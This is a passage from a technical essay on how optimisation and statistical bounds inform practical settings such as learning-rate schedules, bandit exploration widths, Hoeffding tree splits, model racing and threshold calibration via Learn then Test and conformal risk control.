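| ImageNet, ResNet-50, error (%) | 33.00 | 28.35 | 26.48 | 23.10 | 23.11 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, error (%) | 30.11 | 28.53 | 28.36 | 24.56 | 24.82 |
| German–English translation, perplexity | 8.07 | 7.52 | 7.62 | 7.17 | 7.10 |
| Small GPT model, perplexity | 20.20 | 19.48 | 18.99 | 18.65 | 18.60 |

The older theoretical schedules did badly. Defazio and colleagues found that, allowing for random variation, linear decay matched or beat the cosine schedule on every task except the vision transformer. Linear decay was also slightly better on language models at every size they tested, from 117 million to 3.5 billion parameters. For the model with 284 million parameters, the loss was 2.888 with linear decay and 2.891 with cosine. The advantage is small, but it shows that theory produced a schedule at least as good as the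 one practitioners had found by trial and error.

Defazio and colleagues also tried to improve on the worst case. They recorded the length of the gradient at every step of one run, then computed the schedule for the next run by minimising the bound for that sequence. This refined schedule gives more weight to steps with small gradients. It included a warmup, which practitioners had previously added without a theoretical reason, and it beat linear decay on five of the ten tasks. It had mixed results on two others and failed completely on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On those two, the networks fitted every training example near the end of the run, so the gradients shrank almost to zero, and the refined schedule raised the rate so steeply that training would have diverged. The calculation treats the recorded gradients as fixed, even though changing the schedule can change them.

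### Averaging in place of a schedule

Schedule-Free training, which Defazio and others introduced in 2024, replaces the falling learning rate with an average of the weights computed during training. It keeps a fast-moving set of weights z and a running average x of z's values so far. It computes each gradient at a point between the two, typically 0.1z + 0.9x, and uses it to update z. The final model is x. Plain averaging has a long history in optimisation theory but works badly for neural networks. Computing the gradients near the average made averaging practical. The method also allows training to stop at any time, without planning the length of the run in advance.

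The method has done well in AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms. Entries in its self-tuning track must train a range of models with the same settings and are scored on how quickly they reach fixed targets. Schedule-Free AdamW won the first competition. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) found that it also beat, by a large margin, two methods that estimate the learning rate during training. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which an updated version came first among 13 entries and reached the target on six of nine tasks. Second place went to what was in effect a well-tuned AdamW.

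This is good evidence for the schedule, but the base learning rate still came from experience. Kasimbeg and colleagues ran 100 configurations of each of four other algorithms, and the learning rate was consistently one of the two most important settings. For one AdamW variant, the best rates for two speech-recognition models hardly overlapped. With one configuration shared across all nine tasks, that variant scored about a third lower than it could with separate tuning for each task. These results fit the bound, where the best rate is proportional to D/G and every task has its own D and G.

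Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, tries to remove the base rate as well. The inequality at the start of this section bounds how far the weights are from the best ones after one step. The rate that minimises this bound is the excess loss divided by the squared length of the gradient, known as the Polyak step size. It doesn't depend on D, but it requires knowing the lowest possible loss. Defazio adapted the formula to AdamW, and it did better than a grid search over learning rates on a model with 120 million parameters. His published algorithm leaves out the lowest possible loss, in effect setting it to zero, although he estimates it at about 2.07 for a model with 500 million parameters. The derivation therefore only partly supports the version that works, as with Vapnik's rule for choosing model size.

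The most striking result in *ScheduleFree+* is how predictable the loss becomes. The convex bound shrinks as 1/√t, a rate that people usually regard as too pessimistic for real training. Defazio fitted the curve

loss = A/√(t + B) + C

to part of a run with 500 million parameters and 500 billion tokens. He used only the stretch between 5% and 15% of the way through, and the curve predicted nearly the same losses as he measured in the rest of the run. The bound supplied the form of the curve, and the three constants came from the data.

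On long runs, with 1,000 tokens per parameter, ScheduleFree+ beat linear decay. For the 120-million-parameter model, linear decay needed a run 45% longer to reach the same loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, ScheduleFree+ did slightly worse than linear decay on the larger models. The original method also had a fault that the theory did not predict. It broke down when each batch contained about two million tokens, half the size at which ordinary AdamW does, because its designers had removed AdamW's momentum after early tests on small models showed no benefit from it. Restoring the momentum solved the problem.

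### Training beyond the stable step size

The best-known theoretical limit on the learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves. If L is an upper limit on the curvature in any direction, then one step of gradient descent, with the gradient computed on all the training data, satisfies

loss after ≤ loss before − γ(1 − γL/2) · (length of gradient)².

This inequality doesn't require convexity. The loss is certain to fall if γ is below 2/L, and the guaranteed fall is largest at γ = 1/L. The 2/L limit is exact for a quadratic with curvature L. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − γL, so if γ is above 2/L, the weights swing from side to side with growing amplitude.

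Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the largest curvature during training and found that it kept rising at low learning rates. In one standard image network trained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, the learning rate would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps, about 50 times faster.

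At the higher rate, the curvature rose to 2/γ, here 12.5, and then stayed at or just above that value. The weights began to swing and the loss sometimes went up, but over longer periods it kept falling. Cohen and colleagues found this pattern across many architectures and tasks. They also tested setting the rate to 1 divided by the current curvature, which is supposed to be optimal. A fixed rate of 1 divided by the initial curvature clearly did better, even though it often exceeded the limit later in training. The exact pattern holds only when each gradient uses all the training data, but high rates also steer SGD towards regions with lower curvature.

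The limit is still useful at the start of training. For the network above, 1 divided by the initial curvature is 0.16, the rate that worked. The assumption that the curvature is a fixed property of the problem was wrong.

### Adam and its repair

Adam, the optimiser AdamW is based on, keeps two moving averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small gradients still move. Two hyperparameters, β₁ and β₂, set how slowly the averages discount older values. The original 2015 paper included a proof that Adam's average regret goes to zero on convex problems.

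Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found an error in Adam's convergence proof. The proof assumes that the effective learning rate never rises, but the rate does rise when a large gradient fades from Adam's running average of squared gradients. Their counterexample has a single weight x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at every third step and −x at the others, with C above 2. Over three steps the losses sum to (C − 2)x, which is smallest at x = −1.

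With C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, once the averages settle, Adam responds to the large gradient by moving x by −1.05 times the learning rate. It then moves x by +0.76 and +0.97 times the learning rate at the next two steps. The net movement is to the right, so x ends up at +1, the worst point available. Plain SGD would move x by −3, +1 and +1 times the learning rate, which is a net movement in the right direction. Adam fails because its division shrinks the one informative gradient to about the same size as the two misleading ones.

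Reddi and colleagues proved that a failure of this kind exists for every pair of settings with β₁ below √β₂. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) point out in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that these pairs include the settings used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. They extend the result to all values of β₁ and β₂, and to AdamW and the newer optimiser Muon. In their example, the large slope is only slightly above 2, so the average regret stays above zero but can be small.

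The repair, AMSGrad, divides by the largest value that the average of squares has reached, which prevents the effective rate from rising again. AMSGrad has a regret bound of order √T, but Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a gap in its proof too and proposed fixes. In Reddi and colleagues' first experiments, AMSGrad matched or beat Adam on some common problems, but Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still seems to be more widely used. Developers who chose an optimiser by its guarantee would have given up Adam and AdamW, which were used to train most of the large language models described here.

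The analysis did produce one useful piece of advice, which is to choose a large β₂. Adam fails in the example because the influence of large gradients decays too quickly, and Reddi and colleagues note that large values of β₂ help in practice. However, the bound doesn't determine how large β₂ should be. The recommended default was 0.999, while the three language models above were trained with 0.95.

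### Variance reduction

SGD's steps are noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Variance reduction reduces this noise by using gradients from an earlier point in training. One common form periodically saves a copy of the weights and computes the gradient on the full dataset at those weights. Each later step takes the batch's gradient at the current weights, subtracts the same batch's gradient at the saved weights, and adds the full gradient. If the batch's gradient differs from the full gradient in the same way at both sets of weights, most of the noise cancels.

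Variance reduction has a large theoretical advantage over SGD on smooth, strongly convex problems (roughly, those that curve upwards in every direction). Its error shrinks by a constant factor with each pass through the data, whereas SGD's shrinks only as a power of the number of steps. Defazio and Bottou (2018), in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, measured how much noise the method removed in modern convolutional networks and concluded that it was ineffective.

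The cancellation requires the two gradients to be closely related. If they have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the original. The method therefore cuts the variance by 80% at a correlation of 0.9 but increases it when the correlation is below 0.5. Tondji, Kashubin and Cisse (2021), in *Variance Reduction in Deep Learning*, name dropout and data augmentation (training on randomly altered images) among the causes of failure. Both add new randomness at every step, so the same batch can produce quite different gradients each time. The idea may still have some use, since Tondji and colleagues report faster training on CIFAR and ImageNet with a variant designed for deep learning.

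### Does uneven slack explain the difference?

Checking whether a bound's assumptions hold isn't enough to tell whether its recommendations will work. Linear decay is derived from a convex bound for plain SGD, yet it works on non-convex networks with an optimiser the theorem doesn't cover. The curvature limit doesn't require convexity, but the setting it recommended was 50 times too slow.

For the curvature limit, the slack inequality from the first section gives a clear answer. If the actual curvature along a step is c, the bound exceeds the true loss after the step by

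½(L − c)γ² · (length of gradient)².

The slack in the bound grows with the square of the learning rate, so minimising the bound favours a rate that is too low. On CIFAR-10, with L = 2,227.6 and a learning rate of 0.16, the bound allows the loss to rise in a single step by 28 times the squared length of the gradient. In practice, the loss fell over the course of training.

The inequality is less informative about schedules. Nobody can calculate the slack without knowing D and G, and we have no reason to think it is the same for every schedule. But transferring a learning rate from one schedule to another doesn't require equal slack. If the true loss has the form A/γ + Bγ + C, the transferred rate is correct when A/B changes between schedules by the same factor as a/b does in the bound, even if the bound is far too large. The sweep by Schaipp and colleagues suggests that this was true for their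 model.

The factor D/G cancels only if D and G stay roughly the same when the schedule changes. Schaipp and colleagues state this condition for G, since the learning rate can affect the gradients. In their experiments, treating G as constant was a good enough approximation. The approximation was poor for the refined schedules on CIFAR, where the gradients nearly vanished. The curvature limit fails in the same way, because L depends heavily on the learning rate being chosen. Variance reduction depends on a correlation that can disappear as the weights move.

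The examples that rule out a convergence guarantee for Adam are valid, but they use gradient patterns on which Adam fails because it quickly discounts old gradients. A worst-case comparison between Adam and AMSGrad mostly measures how each handles such patterns. If these patterns are rare in ordinary training, Adam's worst case is much further from its typical performance than AMSGrad's is, and the ranking is of little use to practitioners.

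The slack inequality explains these results only after the fact, since measuring the slack requires the training runs that the bound was supposed to make unnecessary. It takes less compute to check whether the quantities that the bound treats as constant actually are. Two short runs at different learning rates would have shown that the curvature changes.

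## Setting how much to explore

An algorithm that learns by acting has to decide what to try next, and a bad choice earns less reward. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, which has several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In each of n rounds, the algorithm plays one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Its regret grows if it always plays the arm that looks best so far, because it may never discover that another is better, but also if it keeps testing every arm, because it wastes rounds on bad ones.

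Many bandit algorithms give each arm a score equal to its estimated reward plus a confidence width, then play the arm with the highest score. An arm can score highly because its past rewards were high, or because the algorithm has played it so rarely that the estimate may be far too low. The width therefore controls how much the algorithm explores.

The best-known version is UCB1 (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"), for rewards between 0 and 1. Hsu, Kveton and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Regret Minimization*, write its score as

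average reward so far + γ √( 2 ln n / T ),

where T is the number of times the algorithm has played the arm. The value of γ from theory is 1. The width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, with a failure probability of n^(−4) for each arm in each round. That is small enough for the total to stay small when one adds it up over all arms and rounds.

UCB1 keeps playing a worse arm until the width for that arm has shrunk to about the gap between its average reward and the best arm's. This takes at most about 2γ² ln n / gap² plays. With 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.2, that is 460 plays for γ = 1 and 115 for γ = 0.5. Halving the width multiplier γ saves about three quarters of these plays, which is a strong incentive to reduce it.

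### Searching among many candidates

Bayesian optimisation applies the same rule when each trial is expensive and there are too many candidates to try them all. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every candidate a predicted value and a standard deviation, and assumes that similar candidates have similar values. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed the resulting method, GP-UCB, which picks the candidate with the highest

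predicted value + √β · standard deviation.

They proved a regret bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ if, in round t with N candidates,

β = 2 ln( N t² π² / (6δ) ).

With 1,000 candidates and a 10% failure allowance, β is 37.8 in round 100, so the width is about 6.2 standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity falls that far above its mean less than once in a billion draws.

People rarely use a width this large. Srinivas and colleagues divided β by five in their experiments, which reduces the width in this example to about 2.8. *Mastering the exploration-exploitation trade-off in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) repeats a complaint that the schedule from the proof explores too much and so does poorly in practice. It also describes a variant that draws β at random.

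The more recent *GIT-BO* (2025) uses an even smaller width. It applies the rule to problems with a hundred or more dimensions, using a pretrained neural network in place of the Gaussian process. In a comparison of widths, 1.65 standard deviations had the best average rank (2.0), just ahead of 1.96 (2.25), while 2.45 came last (4.75). Since 1.65 was the smallest width tested, the best value could be smaller. The paper's theory requires a width above 5 in round 100 if a 10% chance of failure is allowed.

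### How much narrower widths save

Hsu and colleagues measured the savings by running bandit algorithms with many different widths on thousands of simulated problems. The table shows average regret. LinUCB and UCB-GLM are versions of the rule for arms described by a list of features.

| Problem | Algorithm | Width from theory | Best width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, rewards of 0 or 1 | UCB1 | 354.4 | 47.2 |
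| 10 arms, rewards anywhere from 0 to 1 | UCB1 | 355.7 | 17.2 |
| 100 arms with features, numerical rewards | LinUCB | 341.8 | 49.1 |
| 100 arms with features, rewards of 0 or 1 | UCB-GLM | 193.7 | 59.0 |
| 10 arms, rewards of 0 or 1 | Thompson sampling | 46.1 | 33.8 |

Thompson sampling, in the last row, draws a plausible average reward for each arm from a probability distribution based on the data so far, rather than adding a width, and plays the arm with the highest draw. Tuning the spread of that distribution helps only a little. But for arms with features, theorists widen the distribution to prove a regret bound, and tuning then cuts the regret from 341.4 to 56.5. Most of the avoidable regret therefore seems to come from the allowances made for the proof.

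Sharma and Suggala (2025), in *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits*, put the tuning parameter α inside the square root, so the width grows with √α. The known guarantees hold for α ≥ 1 and are tightest at α = 1, but the best value in their experiments was often lower. In one application, the arms were 11 learning rates for training image classifiers, and the reward was the classifier's accuracy. From 200 earlier tasks, their method learned α = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. These values reduce the width to 32% and 71% of its size at α = 1.

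Researchers also cut confidence widths without any tuning procedure. Thananjeyan, Kandasamy and colleagues (*Resource Allocation in Multi-armed Bandit Exploration*, 2021) multiplied theirs by 0.2 because they found the proved widths "very conservative", and they describe such scaling as common in applied work. They wanted to identify the best arm, so regret during the search didn't matter. A width one fifth as large needs roughly 25 times fewer plays to separate two arms. Their algorithms still found the best of 16 arms almost every time, but with only ten runs per setting they could easily have missed a small rise in failures. Part of the cut didn't weaken the guarantee, because their formula allows for noise with a standard deviation of 1, and rewards of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5.

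### Where the excess comes from

UCB1 makes the same kind of allowance for noise. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, which a fair coin flip reaches, and UCB1's width is set for this maximum. If the true variance is 1/16, half the width is enough. An arm in the second row of the table has a fifth of the variance of an arm with the same average in the first row. With the width from theory, UCB1's regret is almost the same in both rows, because the formula doesn't depend on the variance. With the best width, the regret falls by nearly two thirds.

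Another part of the excess comes from the union bound. In the GP-UCB example, β = 37.8 is the sum of 13.8 for covering 1,000 candidates, 19.4 for covering every round, and 4.6 for the 10% failure allowance. With only the last term, the width would be 2.1 standard deviations, close to the values that work in experiments. This is partly luck, since the 10% was arbitrary. But the union bound is clearly wasteful here, because similar candidates tend to be overestimated or underestimated together, and the predictions often change little from one round to the next.

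A regret guarantee also covers problems a practitioner may never meet. Hsu and colleagues drew the average rewards of their ten arms uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the best arm beat the others by about 0.45 on average. Few of these problems need as much exploration as one where the top arms are almost equal. Sharma and Suggala give an extreme case with two arms, whose rewards are uniformly distributed over separate intervals of length 1. Playing each arm once identifies the better one, so the best width is zero.

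### What a narrow width can cost

A narrow width reduces regret somewhat in most runs but increases it greatly in a few. The simplest problem Hsu and colleagues tested has 200 rounds and two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Average regret was 10.0 at γ = 1 and reached its minimum of 4.2 near γ = 0.3.

If we go further and set γ to zero, the algorithm plays each arm once and then always plays the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, the better arm returns 0 on its only trial and the worse arm returns 1. The worse arm's average can never fall to zero, so the algorithm never tries the better arm again. The regret in such a run is about 40 after 200 rounds and 2,000 after 10,000. Averaged over all runs, the regret after 10,000 rounds is therefore at least 320, whereas with γ = 1 UCB1's would be less than 100.

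Some of this risk remains even at γ = 0.3. In 2.6% of runs, the better arm gives no reward on its first four plays, which lowers its score to 0.49. The other arm's average stays near 0.4, and the algorithm has to play it about 120 times before its score falls below 0.49. By then the run has lost about 24, nearly six times the average loss. At γ = 1, the algorithm would return to the better arm after playing the other about seven times.

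The bound greatly exaggerates the danger of narrow confidence intervals. At γ = 0.3, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 15% per arm and round. Summed over two arms and 200 rounds, these limits come to 59, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. At γ = 1, the sum is about one in four million. The bound is therefore much looser for narrow intervals, which pushes the setting that optimizes it towards too much exploration.

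The risk of setting the width too small grows with the number of rounds, because a run that settles on the wrong arm keeps losing. Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020) warn in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* that such a width can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A width tuned on short runs may therefore be too narrow for long ones.

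UCT, a method for searching the tree of possible moves in a game, applies the UCB rule at every position. Its widths aren't valid confidence bounds, because the rewards seen at one position depend on choices that the algorithm is still changing further down the tree. *Gaussian Process Bandits for Tree Search* (Dorard and Shawe-Taylor, 2010) reports that UCT did very well at Go, but that later work proved it can have very high regret on other trees because its bounds are too optimistic.

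The best width isn't always below the one from theory. For two arms with success rates of 0.5 and about 0.51, Sharma and Suggala learned α = 5.0, more than twice the width at α = 1. I would not put much weight on the exact number, because each training run had only 20 rounds, far too few to tell such arms apart.

They also prove that no method can match the best width on every problem, even in the long run. If the rewards are normally distributed with an unknown variance V, and each worse arm falls short of the best by the same gap, any algorithm that does reasonably well on all such problems must have at least

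x / ln(1 + x), with x = gap²/V,

times the regret of UCB with the best width. When the gap is a tenth of the standard deviation, this factor is 1.005, so not knowing the variance costs almost nothing. When the gap equals the standard deviation, the factor is 1.44.

### Tuning the width

The theorem allows tuning on problems similar to the new one, which Hsu and colleagues do by simulation. They found that average regret falls and then rises as the width grows, so their method can repeatedly discard a third of the remaining range of widths. For UCB1 with ten arms and rewards of 0 or 1, tuning with 50 simulated runs cut the regret from 354.4 to 63.6, and 1,000 runs brought it to 49.2. For Thompson sampling, tuning with 50 runs raised the regret from 46.1 to 74.9, because the default was already good and the estimates were noisy. This tuning requires a realistic simulator or plenty of data from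 similar problems, and the tuned width no longer has the original guarantee.

Regret balancing, by Pacchiano and colleagues, tunes the width during the run and keeps a guarantee. It runs several copies of an algorithm, with widths of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on times the proved value. Each copy has a candidate regret bound proportional to its width times the square root of the number of rounds it has played. The bound for a narrow copy may be false. In each round, the method plays the copy with the smallest candidate bound, which keeps all the bounds about equal. A copy with a quarter of the full width therefore gets about 16 times as many rounds as the full-width copy.

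The method tests each copy's candidate bound and drops the copy if the bound fails. The test adds the candidate regret per round and a margin for chance to the copy's average reward. If the bound is true, the sum should be at least as high as the best achievable average reward. If the sum is lower than the average reward another copy has demonstrably achieved, the bound must be false. A narrow copy that has settled on a bad arm eventually fails this test if a wider copy has found a better one.

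The total regret can exceed the bound for the best valid copy by a factor that grows with the number of copies and with the ratio between the narrowest valid width and the narrowest width on the list. If the list goes down to 1/16 of the proved width, then, ignoring constants, the guarantee improves on the one for the full width only if a width below about 15% of the proved value is still valid. This compares two upper limits, so the actual regret may improve in other cases too. Pacchiano and colleagues report no experiments that would settle whether it does.

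Sharma and Suggala also tested corralling, an older family of methods that choose among copies of an algorithm during the run. One version can add regret of order √(MT) for M copies and T rounds, or about 3,200 for ten copies and a million rounds, before constants. On the learning-rate problems, UCB with a width learned from earlier tasks had much lower regret than both corralling methods they tried. The comparison put corralling at a disadvantage, because it had no earlier tasks to learn from and had to choose among values of α as high as 100.

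## Deciding how much data is enough to choose or stop

A confidence width can also determine when an algorithm stops collecting data. If one option's score exceeds another's by more than the uncertainty in the scores, further examples are unlikely to change the choice. People use this rule to grow decision trees from streams of data, to drop weak models partway through a comparison, and to pick a threshold that meets a target error rate.

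### Hoeffding trees

An algorithm normally chooses each question in a decision tree after looking at all the training data. It can't do so when examples arrive in an endless stream and there is no room to store them. Domingos and Hulten proposed Hoeffding trees for this case in 2000. Each leaf keeps counts of the examples that reach it. At regular intervals, the algorithm scores every attribute on which it could split the leaf, often by information gain, the amount by which knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. It splits the leaf if the best attribute leads the second best by more than

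ε = √( R² ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of examples at the leaf and R is the range of the score, which is 1 for information gain with two classes.

With δ = 10⁻⁷, a common choice, ε is 0.20 after 200 examples and 0.09 after 1,000. Two equally good attributes might never differ by that much, so the algorithm also splits on the current leader once ε falls below a tie threshold, usually 0.05. ε reaches 0.05 at about 3,200 examples, and the algorithm then splits however small the lead. The bound therefore decides a split only when one attribute leads by more than ε before then. De Rosa (2016), in *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data*, switched the tie threshold off because it was causing most of the splits. *DFDT* (2025) adds that a fixed threshold can force a split before any attribute is good.

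The formula itself is also wrong for this purpose. Hoeffding's inequality covers averages of independent numbers, and information gain is not an average. Rutkowski, Pietruczuk and colleagues, in *Decision trees for mining data streams based on the McDiarmid's bound*, replaced it with McDiarmid's inequality, which covers any function of independent examples as long as changing one example can't change the result by much. For information gain with K classes, R then becomes

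6(K log₂(en) + log₂(2n)) + 2 log₂ K.

With three classes, 500,000 examples and 95% confidence, the original formula gives an ε of 0.003. The corrected ε is 0.847, more than half the largest possible lead of 1.58. With two classes and δ = 10⁻⁷, reducing ε to 0.05 takes about a billion examples under the corrected formula, compared with 3,200 under the original. The correction is smaller for the Gini index, another common score, where R becomes 8 and the same ε takes about 206,000 examples.

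Correcting the bound made the trees worse. When Rutkowski and colleagues tested the Gini version on synthetic data, the tree never split with small training sets, and they added the tie threshold of 0.05 to get reasonable accuracy. De Rosa reports that these bounds produced single-node trees in all his experiments, even when he required very little confidence.

In *New splitting criteria for decision trees in stationary data streams*, Jaworski, Duda and Rutkowski (2017) derived tighter valid rules and compared them with the original rule, again on synthetic data. The original Hoeffding tree was slightly more accurate than the best tree built with a valid rule, and a tree that used half the original ε was the most accurate. With ε halved, a clear lead triggers a split after a quarter as many examples, so the tree grows faster, and in these experiments accuracy rose with the number of leaves.

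The bound limits the probability of splitting on a different attribute from the one that would look best with unlimited data. If two attributes are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does less harm than waiting, because an unsplit leaf keeps making crude predictions. The bound doesn't account for the harm of waiting, so a valid rule based on it is too cautious.

The form of a bound can still help. De Rosa derived a bound whose width also depends on the number of attributes and the leaf's depth, then tuned its constant factor. On 1,000 synthetic streams, his trees were more accurate than Hoeffding trees with the same number of leaves.

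Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026) report in *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* that Hoeffding trees are still the usual building block for ensembles on data streams. Newer trees drop the Hoeffding test and split when a change detector finds a shift in a leaf's accuracy or mix of classes. These trees do better individually, but in an ensemble they tend to split at the same time and become too similar. Assis and colleagues combined the two rules and got state-of-the-art results. In their account, the Hoeffding rule helps by making the trees in an ensemble differ, a benefit that doesn't depend on its guarantee.

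### Racing

Suppose someone has 100 trained models and 10,000 held-out examples. Testing every model on every example to find the best one takes a million predictions, many of them from models that are obviously poor. Maron and Moore's Hoeffding races, from the early 1990s, avoid much of this work. A race tests all the models side by side and keeps an interval for each one's true error. It drops a model once the lower end of that model's interval rises above the upper end of another's.

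If a race checks 100 models after every 100 examples, up to 10,000 examples, it makes 100 checks on each model. At each check, the model's true error could lie above or below its confidence interval. Dividing a 5% failure probability evenly among these 20,000 possible failures allows each a probability of 1 in 400,000, so the race has at least a 95% chance of never dropping the best model. If the best model has an error of 10%, the race drops a model with 40% error after about 300 examples and one with 20% after about 2,600. Dropping a model with 12% error would take about 64,500 examples, so that model remains at the end.

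The allowance for repeated checks is necessary. If someone computes an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true value is about 19%.

Like UCB1's widths, these intervals allow for the largest possible variance. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the observed variance V instead. One version, for losses between 0 and 1, has the margin

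√( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The table compares the two margins for 10,000 examples and a failure probability of 1 in 400,000.

| Error rate | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.029 |

The variance-aware bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's when errors are rare. With few examples, however, its second term dominates and makes it looser. With 200 examples and a 10% error rate, its margin is 0.27, compared with 0.18 for Hoeffding.

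Racing benefits more if it compares two models example by example. If the models have error rates of 10% and 12%, and exactly one of them is right on 4% of the examples, the difference between their errors is zero on the other 96%, so its variance is only about 0.04. The empirical Bernstein bound can separate these models after about 7,700 examples. Hoeffding's inequality still needs 64,500, since it uses only the range of the difference, from −1 to 1. Even the empirical Bernstein bound is fairly cautious, since a normal approximation would need only about 2,100.

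These guarantees apply to models that have finished training. Hyperband and similar methods save more computation by abandoning weak configurations partway through training, but a confidence interval for a model's current error can't rule out that the model would have overtaken the others with more training.

### Choosing a setting that meets a target

Keeping some error below a fixed limit often matters more than finding the best model. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a series of hypothesis tests. For example, suppose a filter blocks a prompt when its risk score is above a threshold. The developer has 10,000 fresh examples of harmful prompts and wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of harmful prompts will get through.

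1. List the candidate thresholds, say 100 of them, before looking at these examples.
2. For each threshold, suppose that more than 10% of harmful prompts would get through. Calculate a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of seeing so few get through if that were true. The exact binomial calculation works for yes/no outcomes. For other bounded losses, there are p-values based on Hoeffding's inequality and a relative of it.
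3. Keep the thresholds with a p-value of at most 0.05/100. This is the union bound again. It keeps every threshold that let through no more than about 900 of the 10,000 prompts.
4. Choose any of the thresholds that remain, such as the one that blocks the fewest harmless prompts.

With probability at least 95%, every threshold that passes meets the target, so the developer can choose among them using the same data. If none passes, the method returns no threshold.

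The correction for 100 candidates is unnecessary here because a stricter threshold never lets more prompts through. One can test thresholds from strictest to most lenient, run each test at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. A mistake can happen only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes, which has a probability of at most 5%. This raises the limit from about 900 prompts to about 950. Hoeffding's inequality, used instead of the binomial calculation, would give limits of about 800 with the correction and 880 without it.

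In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set two thresholds together for an image classifier. One rejected unfamiliar images, and the other determined how many labels to offer for the rest. They searched a grid of about a million pairs with 8,000 calibration images, allowing a 10% chance of missing their targets. Their test passes this allowance from successful settings to others on the grid. The procedure missed its targets in 10% of repetitions, so it used almost all of the allowance. A uniform convergence bound did poorly in their other examples because it also has to be accurate for settings that nobody would choose.

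Bounds computed from held-out data are the most dependable in this family, which follows from the slack inequality in the first section. All the settings are tested on the same items, so they all get the same margin, which is only 0.019 for 100 settings in the earlier example with 10,000 held-out items. The setting with the smallest bound is therefore the one with the lowest held-out error, and the bound adds a guarantee without changing which setting is chosen. With bounds computed from training data, the margin usually varies with the setting.

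Reusing the data weakens the guarantee. If a team adjusts its thresholds after seeing the results and tests again on the same prompts, it is testing thresholds that were not on the original list. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

*Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) proves guarantees for tuning several continuous settings on a sample of related problems. The number of problems needed grows with the pseudo-dimension, a counterpart of VC dimension for numerical losses.

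### Conformal risk control

A weaker guarantee needs even less margin. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) chooses a setting λ so that the expected loss on the next example is at most α. The loss must have an upper limit B and must never rise as λ increases. In one test, a model marked which pixels of a medical image showed a polyp. Raising λ made it mark more pixels, so it missed a smaller share of the polyp.

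The method computes the average loss on n calibration examples at each λ, then takes the smallest λ for which

( n · average loss + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This amounts to adding one imaginary example with the worst possible loss. For α = 0.1, B = 1 and 1,000 examples, the average loss has to be at most 0.0991. With Hoeffding's inequality at 90% confidence, even a single setting would need an average loss below 0.066.

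To prove this, suppose we could also see the next example and chose the smallest λ whose average loss over all n + 1 examples was at most α. The next example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would be at most α. The real method gives that example the largest possible loss, so its λ is never smaller, and a larger λ can't increase the loss.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that, for independent examples and under mild conditions on the loss, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which limits how overcautious the method can be. On the polyp images, with a target of 0.1 and 1,000 calibration examples, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 0.0987. On everyday photographs, with 4,000 calibration examples, it was 0.0996.

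The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, not for each one. In the polyp test, the measured loss had a standard deviation of 0.0114 between splits, which suggests it was above 0.1 in a large share of them. Part of that variation came from the limited number of test images. A developer who will calibrate once and needs confidence in that particular threshold should use Learn then Test.

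The guarantee can fail completely if the loss sometimes rises with λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases where the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They restore the guarantee by replacing each example's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any larger value, but this can be very cautious if the loss rises often. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a less cautious version that adjusts the average loss instead of each example's loss, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives the guarantee from stability, which means roughly that adding one example hardly changes the result.

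### Error bars for language-model evaluations

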